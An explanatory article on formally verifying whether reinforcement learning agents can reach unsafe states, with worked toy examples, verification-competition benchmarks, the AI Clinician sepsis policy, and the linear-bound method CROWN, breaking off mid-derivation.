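# Safety verification of reinforcement learning agents: deciding whether an agent can reach an unsafe state

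## Reinforcement learning agents, closed loops and reachable states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have applied it to robots, cars and the planning of medical treatment. Safety verification of such an agent means deciding, by a proof or an example of failure, whether the agent can ever bring about a state that must not occur, such as a collision or a dangerous dose. The techniques come from control theory and from formal methods, the part of computer science that establishes properties of programs mathematically. They are hard to apply to learned agents because the agent's decision rule is a neural network whose parameters are set by training rather than by hand, and because the agent applies that rule repeatedly to a world that its earlier actions have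 changed.

### What training leaves behind

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write it as a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward, a single number. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training aims to maximise the return, the discounted sum of everything the agent will still earn:

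$$g_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, describe how one common method, deep Q-learning, arrives at such a rule. A neural network takes in the state and puts out, for each available action, an estimate $q_\theta(s,a)$ of the return that would follow; $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. After each step the algorithm forms a better-informed estimate, namely the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted best estimate at the new state $s'$. It then nudges the weights so as to shrink the squared difference

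$$\big[(r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_\theta(s',a')) - q_\theta(s,a)\big]^2.$$

After training, the weights are fixed, and the policy is to take the action with the highest estimated value. Other algorithms adjust the policy more directly, but they also end with a fixed network.

The network that controls a robot can be very small. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained networks with fewer than 500 weights to steer the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, to a target without a map. Each network takes nine numbers (seven laser distance readings, plus the direction and distance of the target), passes them through two layers of 16 ReLU units, and outputs scores for moving forward, turning left and turning right. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The reward at each step was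 three times the distance gained towards the target, minus 0.001, with 1 added for arriving and 1 subtracted for a collision.

A verification result for a policy applies only to the weights that were checked, and further training can invalidate it. Amir's group counted 21 cases in which policies trained with a refined version of deep Q-learning gained a desirable property and then lost it after more training. There were 10 such cases with Reinforce and one with PPO.

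Landers and Doryab use "state" for the information the agent has at a given time, but verification needs a state to be a full description of the agent and its environment at one moment, as far as the model represents them. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts everything outside the agent as environment. The network receives only an observation, which may leave out much of the state. The Turtlebot's laser beams point 30 degrees apart, so a chair leg between two of them is missing from the observation even though it is part of the state.

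### The closed loop and the safety question

Policy and environment together form a closed loop: the action changes the state, the new state yields a new observation, and the observation determines the next action. Landers and Doryab explain the term with a car's cruise control. An open-loop version holds the accelerator in one position whatever the road does, while a closed-loop version measures the speed and corrects for hills and wind. Fixing the policy removes every choice from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. If nothing in the loop is random, each start state leads to exactly one run, a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$

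To turn this into a safety question, someone has to specify where the agent may start, what must not happen, and for how long. The initial set $X_0$ holds the possible start states. The unsafe set $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ holds the states that must never occur. The horizon $T$ is the length of time for which the question is posed, either a fixed number of steps or unlimited. The closed loop is safe if

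$$\forall s_0 \in X_0,\ \forall t \le T:\quad s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}},$$

that is, if no run from the initial set enters the unsafe set within the horizon. Marzari and colleagues state the version with an unlimited horizon, where $t$ ranges over all steps.

The same condition can be stated geometrically. The reachable set is the set of all states that the closed loop can enter from $X_0$ within the horizon. The loop is safe exactly when the reachable set and the unsafe set have no state in common. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of reachability analysis to software verification, where it can show, for example, that a concurrent program never deadlocks.

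"No run" covers everything the environment may do as well as every start. An aircraft benchmark in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), which documents a yearly comparison of verification tools, makes the difference plain. Neural networks advise a pilot each second how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may follow the advice with any of several accelerations. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tool CORA proved that the two stay apart over the ten steps if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. With the least favourable permitted acceleration at every step, CORA found a violation. The networks and start states were identical; only the assumption about the pilot had changed. (Where the environment is random, one can also ask how probable an unsafe run is, which is a different question from whether one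 exists.)

### A vehicle and an obstacle

A toy system makes these definitions concrete enough to compute by hand. A vehicle stands $d$ metres from an obstacle. Each second it moves

$$v = \max(0,\ 0.5d - 1)$$

metres towards the obstacle, so that the new distance is $d - v$. The initial set is every $d$ in $[8, 10]$, and every $d \le 0$ is unsafe. The policy is a network with a single ReLU unit, weight 0.5 and bias −1. Here the weights come from a pencil instead of from training, which makes no difference to the verification. The state is one number and the policy observes it exactly.

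From $d = 8$, the vehicle moves $0.5 \cdot 8 - 1 = 3$ metres, to $d = 5$. It then moves 1.5 metres, to 3.5, and 0.75 metres, to 2.75. The gap between $d$ and 2 halves every second, from 6 metres to 3, 1.5 and then 0.75. The vehicle therefore approaches a distance of 2 metres without reaching it, so it always stays clear of the obstacle in this run.

This answers the safety question for one start state. The question also covers the infinitely many other start states in the interval from 8 to 10, each with its own run.

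### Safe, unsafe or unknown

It is impossible to simulate infinitely many runs, and the exact reachable set of a closed loop with a real neural network in it is usually too complex to compute. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a simpler set guaranteed to contain the reachable set. *VESPA* (2026), a method for checking and repairing policies, builds enclosures from boxes or zonotopes (box-like shapes with slanted sides) and computes how they change at each step of the closed loop.

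If the enclosure shares no states with the unsafe set, neither does the reachable set inside it, which proves the loop safe for every start state. A single counterexample, meaning a concrete run that begins in the initial set and enters the unsafe set, proves the loop unsafe. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set and no counterexample has been found, the answer is unknown, because the overlap may contain states the loop can reach or only states the enclosure added. For the toy vehicle, "all distances from −1 to 10" is a correct enclosure but too loose to be useful. An enclosure alone can prove the loop unsafe only if the whole enclosure lies inside the unsafe set at some moment, because every run must then be in the unsafe set too.

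*VESPA* returns "unsafe" as soon as a box extends beyond the safe set, an overlap classed as "unknown" in the terms used above. It warns that this "unsafe" verdict may be inaccurate, but its "safe" verdict is always a proof.

All three verdicts occur in practice. Sasaki and colleagues report CORA's results on 23 benchmark questions about neural controllers, some of which concern reaching a goal rather than avoiding a danger. CORA verified 14 (one of them only for a smaller initial set), falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with enclosures, because an ordinary numerical simulation of continuous motion contains small errors and can't prove the violation by itself.

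One of the two unknown results is for a spacecraft docking controller trained with reinforcement learning. For 40 seconds, it must keep the craft's speed below a limit that rises with distance. The simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grows explosively over time, and the tool had no answer after 95 seconds of computing. The benchmark also leaves little margin, because in the tightest corner of the initial set the craft already moves at 0.396 against a limit of 0.403. The controller may well be safe, with the enclosure too loose to prove it.

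A verification method is sound if it never answers "safe" when the modelled system is unsafe, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that prints "unknown" for every input is sound. According to Landers and Doryab, methods that translate the network exactly into logical constraints are slow but can be complete, while methods that compute with enclosures are faster and sound but sometimes give no definite answer. Soundness covers only the modelled system, so if the real road is more slippery than the road in the model, a sound method can return "safe" for a vehicle that crashes.

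### Why reward and test runs leave the question open

An agent that earns a high return does well on average, but the safety question concerns every run. With a reward like the Turtlebot's, which is 1 for arriving and −1 for colliding, a policy that collides once in a thousand runs averages 0.998 on this part of the reward, compared with 1 for a policy that never collides. This small difference gives training little signal for eliminating the remaining collisions. Discounting can shrink the difference further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 200 steps ahead counts for about 13% of its nominal penalty.

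Test runs can cover only finitely many initial states, and the initial set is usually infinite. They also sample only the situations the policy steered into, and a changed policy or a different building leads to different situations.

A policy that scores well in training can still have unsafe faults. Amir's group trained policies for a Turtlebot and kept only the 780 that had reached the target in at least 96% of their training attempts. For 752 of these, a verifier found sensor readings at which the policy would drive forward into an obstacle although another direction was free. When the group also counted three kinds of endless turning on the spot as faults, 778 policies had at least one. These figures do not measure how often a robot would collide, because the search covered every combination of readings within certain bounds, including some that a robot in an ordinary room might rarely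 or never meet. But the group also reproduced faults of this kind on a physical robot, so the faults were not just artefacts of the encoding.

Falsification is a form of testing that actively searches for a counterexample. Manganaris and colleagues class it as effective for finding bugs but weaker than verification, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. Amir and colleagues compared the two methods on the same collision questions for the Turtlebot policies, using a gradient-based search, which follows the slope of the network's outputs towards bad decisions. The search found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126. In the other 705 cases, the search found no violation even though the policy had one.

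### Sound steps and bad runs

A policy is robust at a state if a small error in the observation there cannot change its action, or can change it only slightly. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy that is robust at every step can still violate safety over a long horizon, because small errors compound. Checking the policy's decisions one at a time is therefore not enough to show that the agent is safe.

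A small change to the toy vehicle shows how. Let it move $\max(0.1,\ 0.5d - 1)$ metres each second, so that it never stops. The altered policy is as robust as the original, because misreading the distance by a centimetre changes the move by at most half a centimetre. From $d = 8$, the run is the same as before for the first five seconds. After that the vehicle moves ten centimetres a second, and it touches the obstacle in the 27th second. With a horizon of 20 seconds, this run would count as safe. Checking whether the next move causes a collision would reveal the fault only at distances of ten centimetres or less, and whether the vehicle ever gets that close is again a question about reachable states.

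In 619 of the 780 trained Turtlebot policies, the verifier found a situation in which the robot turns left, then right, then left again, forever. The robot doesn't crash, but it never reaches its destination. Each turn is harmless on its own, so inspecting any single decision would not reveal the fault.

Reasoning about whole runs takes far more computation than reasoning about single decisions. Checking $t$ consecutive uses of a network with $n$ units is equivalent to checking one network with $t \cdot n$ units, so by Landers and Doryab's account the worst-case effort rises from $2^n$ to $2^{t \cdot n}$. Each of the Turtlebot network's 32 ReLU units is either active or at zero, so there are about four billion combinations for one decision. For twelve decisions, enough for a full turn on the spot, there are $2^{384}$. Actual running times were much shorter than the worst case implies, but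 they also grew with the number of steps. Single-step queries usually finished within seconds, while twelve-step queries usually ran for a few hours. The 9.6% of all queries that hit the 12-hour limit without an answer were all twelve-step queries.

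## Stating the question for a robot, a car or a clinic

To pose a verification question, people must specify four things: the unsafe set, the initial set, the horizon and a model of the environment. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite a definition of safety in which people label the states of the environment as safe or unsafe. Even a flawless proof does not correct a mistake in those labels or in any of the other parts.

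### A car behind a braking car

The benchmarks of Sasaki and colleagues include an adaptive cruise control problem that is small enough to write out in full. One car follows another at motorway speed, and the car in front suddenly slows down. Both cars obey the same equations:

$$\dot x = v,\qquad \dot v = a,\qquad \dot a = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2$$

Here $x$ is a car's position, $v$ its speed, $a$ its acceleration and $a_c$ the acceleration that its driver or controller commands. A dot means "rate of change of". The third equation makes the actual acceleration follow the command with a lag of about half a second, minus a little for air resistance. The four parts of the question are these:

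- Initial set: the lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road and the following car between 10 and 11, so the gap is between 79 and 100 metres. The lead car travels at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, the follower at 30 to 30.2, and neither is accelerating.
- Environment model: the equations above, with a constant command of −2 metres per second squared for the lead car.
- Unsafe set: every state in which the gap is smaller than $10 + 1.4\,v$ metres, where $v$ is the follower's own speed.
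- Horizon: 5 seconds.

A neural network with five layers of 20 units commands the follower's acceleration ten times a second. Its inputs are the gap, the follower's speed, the relative speed, the speed the follower should hold and the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds. Neither car's acceleration is among these inputs, so the braking does not affect them until the lead car's speed has begun to drop. Sasaki and colleagues describe the controller in terms of model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short plan, rather than reinforcement learning, but the safety question would be the same either way.

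At the start the follower needs a gap of about 52 metres. This formal condition is stricter than avoiding a collision, which is how Sasaki and colleagues introduce the task. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind another, has not collided but is already in the unsafe set. The required gap shrinks as the follower slows, to 38 metres at 20 metres per second, so braking helps both by preserving the gap and by lowering the requirement.

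CORA proved that the controller meets this condition, but the condition demands so little that a controller that never brakes would also pass. Suppose the follower ignores the lead car and holds 30.2 metres per second from the least favourable start, with a gap of 79 metres. By the benchmark's own equations, the lead car covers about 139 metres in five seconds and the follower 151, so the gap shrinks to about 67 metres, still some 15 metres more than required. The follower would break the required distance in the seventh second and hit the lead car after a little more than ten.

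CORA's proof is still correct for the question as posed, and the benchmark exists to compare tools rather than to approve cars. But "verified" here does not mean that the car will brake in time.

### How each part can go wrong

The main problem with the cruise control specification is its five-second horizon, because a twelve-second one would expose the car that never brakes. The aircraft benchmark from the same competition also ends too early. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The run begins 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the specification covers only the first ten. During those ten seconds it requires more than 100 feet of vertical distance even though the aircraft are still horizontally apart, which is stricter than avoiding a near collision. But it ends 15 seconds before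 they lose horizontal separation, which is when vertical distance matters most.

The environment model can leave out the dangerous behaviour. If the lead car brakes four times as hard, it stops within five seconds, and the follower that never brakes ends up less than ten metres behind it. The proof for gentle braking does not cover this case. A more demanding model would let the lead car choose any command within a range at every moment. A quantity like this command, which varies within stated bounds and outside the policy's control, is called a disturbance. In the aircraft benchmark, the disturbance is the pilot's choice of acceleration. In a benchmark with a simple car model, it is an error of at most 0.0001 added to one of the inputs. The model also includes timing. The benchmark's cruise controller acts only every tenth of a second, but the tool immrax treats every controller as acting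 continuously, so its results are for a slightly different closed loop.

A model can also allow too much behaviour. For example, a robot may share a narrow corridor with a person who can walk in either direction at 1.5 metres per second. If every contact counts as unsafe, no policy is safe, because the person can walk into a parked robot. A more useful unsafe set includes only contact that occurs while the robot is moving.

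Even then, the initial set must be chosen with care. If the robot travels at 1 metre per second and can slow down by at most 1 metre per second each second, it needs one second and half a metre to stop. In that time the person moves 1.5 metres towards it. If they start less than two metres apart, the robot may still be moving when they make contact, whatever its policy does. A counterexample found there is due to the corridor and the brakes, so retraining the policy won't remove it.

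The opposite temptation is to shrink the initial set, because a smaller set is easier to verify. CORA verified the benchmark of a pole balanced on a cart only after its developers cut the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original length. That leaves $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%, of the original volume, and the proof doesn't cover the other 97%.

### "Always" and "until"

Verification tools need the requirement in a formal language, and the usual choice is a temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". For most of what follows two patterns are enough. Manganaris and colleagues write "always" as $\Box$, so the safety condition from the previous section becomes

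$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{unsafe},$$

or "always not unsafe". A parked car meets it perfectly. To require progress as well, one can use the operator "until", written $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\neg\,\text{unsafe}\ \ \mathcal{U}\ \ \text{goal}.$$

This formula holds for a run that reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe set until then. It places no condition on what happens afterwards, so a robot that reaches its charging station and then rolls down the stairs satisfies it. If the danger persists after arrival, the specification must also include "always not unsafe".

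A single run that reaches an unsafe state disproves "always not unsafe", but unless the specification includes a deadline, no finite run can disprove "eventually reaches the goal", because the agent might still get there later. Signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to continuously varying quantities, expresses deadlines by attaching time intervals to the operators.

A navigation benchmark in the ARCH report combines avoidance with a deadline. A robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3) and must be in a square around (0, 0) after exactly six seconds. On the way, it must stay out of a square obstacle that lies on the straight line between the start and the goal, so it cannot drive there directly.

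### Robots and cars with learned policies

In 2022, Gu and colleagues judged that most applications of reinforcement learning were simulations that did not consider safety, and that real-world use was still a long way off. By 2026, Manganaris and colleagues considered it increasingly viable to deploy learned policies alongside people in unstructured surroundings, giving household assistants, autonomous vehicle controllers and medical assistants as examples.

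Some learned robot policies, however, come from imitating demonstrations rather than from reinforcement learning, and many products combine several methods. In the ARCH benchmarks, reinforcement learning produced the spacecraft docking controller and the baseline controller for the navigation task, while the pendulum and aeroplane controllers learned by copying examples. A claim that a robot or car runs on a learned policy is therefore weak evidence about how its developers trained it.

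The harm a robot or car can do to people nearby depends on its mass and speed. Amir and colleagues reproduced their policies' faults on a physical Turtlebot, which does little damage when it drives into an obstacle. A car at 30 metres per second covers its required 52-metre gap in less than two seconds. In both cases, everyone agrees on what the bad event is and instruments can detect it when it happens, but neither is true in medicine.

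### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* that it affects up to 50 million people, a fifth of whom die each year. Doctors give fluids through a vein and, if blood pressure stays too low, add vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood. Excess fluid accumulates in the body, and too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke. The best doses for an individual patient are unknown.

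*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) presented a policy for choosing these doses, learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues divided each record into four-hour steps, described each step by 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory values, and grouped the steps into 750 clusters of similar patients. These clusters, with two end states for death and discharge, were the states of an MDP. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 actions. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

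Komorowski's group derived the policy without treating anyone. They counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action, turned the counts into transition probabilities, and computed the policy with the highest expected return. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which confined the policy to treatments that clinicians had chosen fairly often.

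The researchers estimated how the policy would have performed using a second set of records, covering 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals. Their method, off-policy evaluation, gives more weight to recorded treatments that resemble what the policy would have done. On a scale from −100 to 100, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the human clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones.

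These results provide little evidence about safety. The estimates are averages, and the link with mortality is a correlation that could arise partly because patients with simpler illnesses are easier to dose and more likely to survive. Good performance on past records also doesn't guarantee that a system will help patients in a hospital. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues cite an alert system for acute kidney injury, unrelated to the AI Clinician, that performed well on such records but worsened outcomes once hospitals used it.

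### From hazards to thresholds

The MDP's own death state is an obvious but poor choice for the unsafe set. Some patients with sepsis die under any treatment, so the death state is reachable under every policy and the verdict would always be "unsafe". One can still ask how probable death is under a given policy, but that requires probabilistic methods. To say that a particular treatment is dangerous, someone has to identify unsafe states that come before death.

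Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician. They followed AMLAS, a method from safety engineering that links each hazard of the whole system to a requirement on its machine-learned part. Expert clinicians, drawing on the medical literature, settled over several rounds on four hazards, one of too little and one of too much for each treatment. The group then expressed each as a measurable condition of the patient together with a dose:

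| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe dose | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians gave the unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure pushed higher | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Likely lack of fluid left untreated | Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
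| Fluid overload made worse | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The pressures are in millimetres of mercury, and the counts come from 984,269 decision points in the Boston records. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation.

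Because each hazard combines a condition with a dose, a verifier would need the state to include the current dose. The unsafe set also needs to include underdosing. If it contained only overdoses, a policy that never gave any drug would count as safe, like the parked car. A car can usually stop and wait, but withholding treatment from a patient with sepsis is one of the hazards.

The table also shows a weakness in the AI Clinician's original safeguard, which restricted the policy to common treatments. A common treatment can still be unsafe. In more than half of the recorded cases of very low blood pressure, for example, the clinicians gave little or no treatment.

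Festor and Jia's group compared the AI Clinician's recommendations with the clinicians' decisions at the same points in the records, and repeated the comparison with a range of blood pressure thresholds. The AI Clinician recommended significantly fewer unsafe doses for three of the hazards. The difference was not significant for the rarest hazard, untreated lack of fluid. In total, the clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079.

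The group then retrained the policy with a reward that subtracted 30 points for each unsafe decision, a penalty they chose by trial and error. The new version made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians. Its estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the clinicians. Part of the drop from 99.5 is automatic, because the new reward includes penalties that the old one lacked.

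Festor and colleagues regard this as evidence that safety need not reduce performance much. But unsafe doses can still happen, because a penalty discourages them without ruling them out, and thousands remained. The test also examined only single decisions, at points that real patients had reached under their clinicians' care, so it did not show which conditions patients would reach if the AI Clinician had chosen every earlier dose as well. Finding that out requires a model of how patients respond, and the group notes that sepsis has no high-performance simulator for exploring safety limits.

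### Why an unsafe patient is harder to define than a collision

A collision between two cars is easy to define, but nobody can specify the blood pressure at which a patient becomes unsafe. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that intensive care units traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65, and that a single target for all patients with sepsis increasingly looks inappropriate. Festor and colleagues list the lack of clear thresholds for low and high pressure among the caveats to the hazards they define.

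The same numbers can also be right for one patient and wrong for another. After some kinds of brain haemorrhage, doctors deliberately raise blood pressure to abnormal levels, which would count as a violation in the table's second row. Some patients near the end of life probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them, and their doctors may have chosen to leave their low pressure untreated. Festor and colleagues found that untreated patients tended to be less ill, so their doctors may have judged the low pressure tolerable. Some of the clinicians' decisions labelled "unsafe" were therefore probably sound, and an agent that learns to avoid every decision with that label would avoid those too.

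The patient record is also incomplete. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that central venous pressure is a poor proxy for fluid volume, but it was the closest one available. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid that a patient loses unnoticed, for instance through the skin and breath. Electronic records omit this loss, and an AI system that works from incomplete fluid data may recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see is already waterlogged. In verification terms, the model's state lacks a variable on which the patient's safety depends.

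Dividing time into steps also hides information. The original AI Clinician averaged repeated measurements within each four-hour step. If a patient's pressure falls to 45 for half an hour and stays at 75 for the rest, the average is about 71, so a verifier using the averages cannot detect the dangerous episode. Duration matters too, because the hazard in the table's first row is sustained low pressure, but its threshold applies to a single moment.

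### The doctor in the loop

The AI Clinician recommends doses and a doctor decides. The closed loop therefore includes the doctor, and the environment model must include an assumption about how doctors respond to bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues measured that response in a simulated intensive care ward with a mannequin, monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. They asked 38 physicians to prescribe for six patients each, before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of every six unsafe.

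The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. Including requests for a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure to 92%. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. The unsafe doses were extreme, so the researchers warn that physicians might catch a smaller share of subtler errors. A specification that assumes the doctor will stop every unsafe dose is therefore inaccurate. Assuming that the doctor accepts every dose is cautious, but may lead to rejecting a system that works acceptably in practice.

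Doctors can block an AI system's advice or choose a better treatment themselves. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. Its recommendations were better than the original decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 physicians six complex cases. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice.

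### Treatment software in use, and what regulators ask

Reinforcement learning for sepsis is still studied mostly on old patient records. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used it to learn when to start vasopressin, an additional drug for patients already receiving a vasopressor. The study covered 14,453 patients, and a summary from the European intensive care society, ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), classes it as retrospective. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective too. According to the review, decision support is acceptable at this stage, but systems need stronger evidence before they act unsupervised.

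Software that adjusts doses has nevertheless reached the market. Digital Health Insights (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared an AI agent from the startup UpDoc for managing insulin in type 2 diabetes. The agent uses language models to communicate with patients and works within predetermined clinical parameters. According to the consultancy Innolitics, its voice AI has only a limited role. The clearance is evidence that regulators will accept automated dosing within a narrow scope, but not that a policy trained like the AI Clinician is treating patients.

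In the United States, much of what a developer has to show depends on the role of the human. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The criteria include that the software gives its recommendations to a health professional and that the professional can independently review the basis for them. A policy that controlled an infusion pump directly would fail the first criterion, and a neural network that gave a dose without reasons would have difficulty meeting the second.

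For software that does count as a device, Festor and colleagues cite the FDA's proposed Total Product Life Cycle framework, which includes safety assurance before a product reaches the market and testing in the field. They offer their four hazards as one way to produce evidence of safety before release, and leave field testing for later work.

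## Checking a single decision of the policy

The simplest verification question about a policy concerns one decision: for every input in a given region, does the network avoid a forbidden action? Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and regard it as the most mature part of the field. With $f$ for the network, $X$ for the region of inputs and $Y$ for the set of forbidden outputs, the policy violates the requirement if

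$$\exists x \in X:\quad f(x) \in Y.$$

The survey's example is a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The network scores three actions, $y_0$ for driving forward, $y_1$ for turning left and $y_2$ for turning right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. $X$ contains the expected sensor readings, plus or minus a bounded error. $Y$ should contain every output in which driving forward scores at least as high as either turn, $y_0 \ge \max(y_1, y_2)$. The survey instead gives the safe condition, $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0$. A verifier given that version would report a violation whenever the robot correctly turned away.

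For the toy vehicle, the verifier must decide whether the next move can hit the obstacle from any distance $d$ between 0.5 and 4 metres. The network outputs the move, $v = \max(0,\ 0.5d - 1)$, and the vehicle collides if the remaining gap $d - v$ is zero or less. Whether a move is safe therefore depends on $d$, so the verifier has to treat the network and the subtraction as one function. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a tool that can do this. It accepts any function built from supported elementary operations, including a policy combined with equations of motion.

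### Exact solving

Let $z$ be the weighted sum inside a ReLU unit. If $z \ge 0$, the unit is active and outputs $z$. If $z \le 0$, it is inactive and outputs 0. Both outputs are linear in the unit's inputs, so the network is hard to analyse only because its units switch between the two cases.

An exact solver assumes a case for every unit, which removes the switches and leaves a list of linear equations and inequalities. These describe the limits of the region $X$, the assumed cases and the forbidden output. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, determines whether any input satisfies all of them. Such an input is a counterexample. If no combination of cases has a solution, the network is safe on the whole region.

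The toy vehicle has one unit and therefore two cases:

- Active: $d$ is at least 2 and the remaining gap is $d - (0.5d - 1) = 0.5d + 1$. A collision would require $d \le -2$, which contradicts $d \ge 2$.
- Inactive: the vehicle stands still and the gap remains $d$. A collision would require $d \le 0$, but the region starts at 0.5.

Neither case has a solution, so the next move is safe.

A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ combinations of cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. Solvers avoid checking most of them. If the cases assumed for the first few units contradict each other, the solver can discard every combination that contains them. It also does not need to split a unit whose sum stays on one side of zero throughout the region. ReluSplitter, a program that generates test problems, makes a property harder to verify by rewriting the network so that more units switch within the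 region, without changing the function the network computes. The effort therefore depends on how a network represents a policy as well as on what the policy does.

No shortcut is likely to work for every network, because the problem is NP-hard. The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a formula made of clauses with three terms each, and no known algorithm solves every such formula quickly. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", the unit

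$$\max(0,\ c - a - b)$$

outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 would spoil the encoding, but the expression $x - \max(0,\ 2x - 1)$ is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and positive in between, so the network can detect them. If the forbidden output is "no clause fails and no input lies in between", a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that quickly settled every question about every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

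*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a benchmark of 100 networks built on this idea. Half the networks encode formulas with a solution and half encode formulas without one, so the organisers know the right answers in advance. However, NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a trained policy may be much easier to verify than a network built to encode a logic formula.

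### Linear bounds

Another approach needs less computation. It computes an enclosure, which is a set that contains every possible output but may also contain values the network can't produce. The crudest version passes intervals through the network. For the toy vehicle with $d$ in $[0.5, 4]$, the sum $0.5d - 1$ lies between −0.75 and 1, so the move lies between 0 and 1. The remaining gap is at least $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. This bound doesn't rule out a collision, so the answer is unknown.

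The bound is loose because it combines the shortest distance with the longest move. The vehicle moves a full metre only from $d = 4$, but intervals do not record which distance goes with which move.

CROWN, the algorithm from which α,β-CROWN developed, keeps this connection by bounding the network with linear functions of its input. It works as follows:

1. For every ReLU unit, find a range $[l, u]$ that contains its sum $z$ for all inputs in the region.
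2. If the range does not cross zero, the unit is linear and needs no approximation. If it does, enclose the unit's output between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \ \le\ \max(0, z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

3. Start from the quantity to be bounded and go backwards through the network. For a lower bound, replace each ReLU output by its lower line if it enters with a positive coefficient, and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. At the end, only the network's inputs remain, in an expression $a \cdot x + b$ that never exceeds the true value.
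4. Minimise this expression over the region. If the region is a box, this is simple: take the low end of each input with a positive coefficient and the high end of each input with a negative one.

For the toy vehicle, $l = -0.75$ and $u = 1$. The move enters the gap $d - v$ with a minus sign, so the upper line applies:

$$v \ \le\ \frac{(0.5d - 1) + 0.75}{1.75} = \frac{2d - 1}{7}.$$

Substituting it gives

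$$d - v \ \ge\ d - \frac{2d - 1}{7} = \frac{5d + 1}{7}.$$

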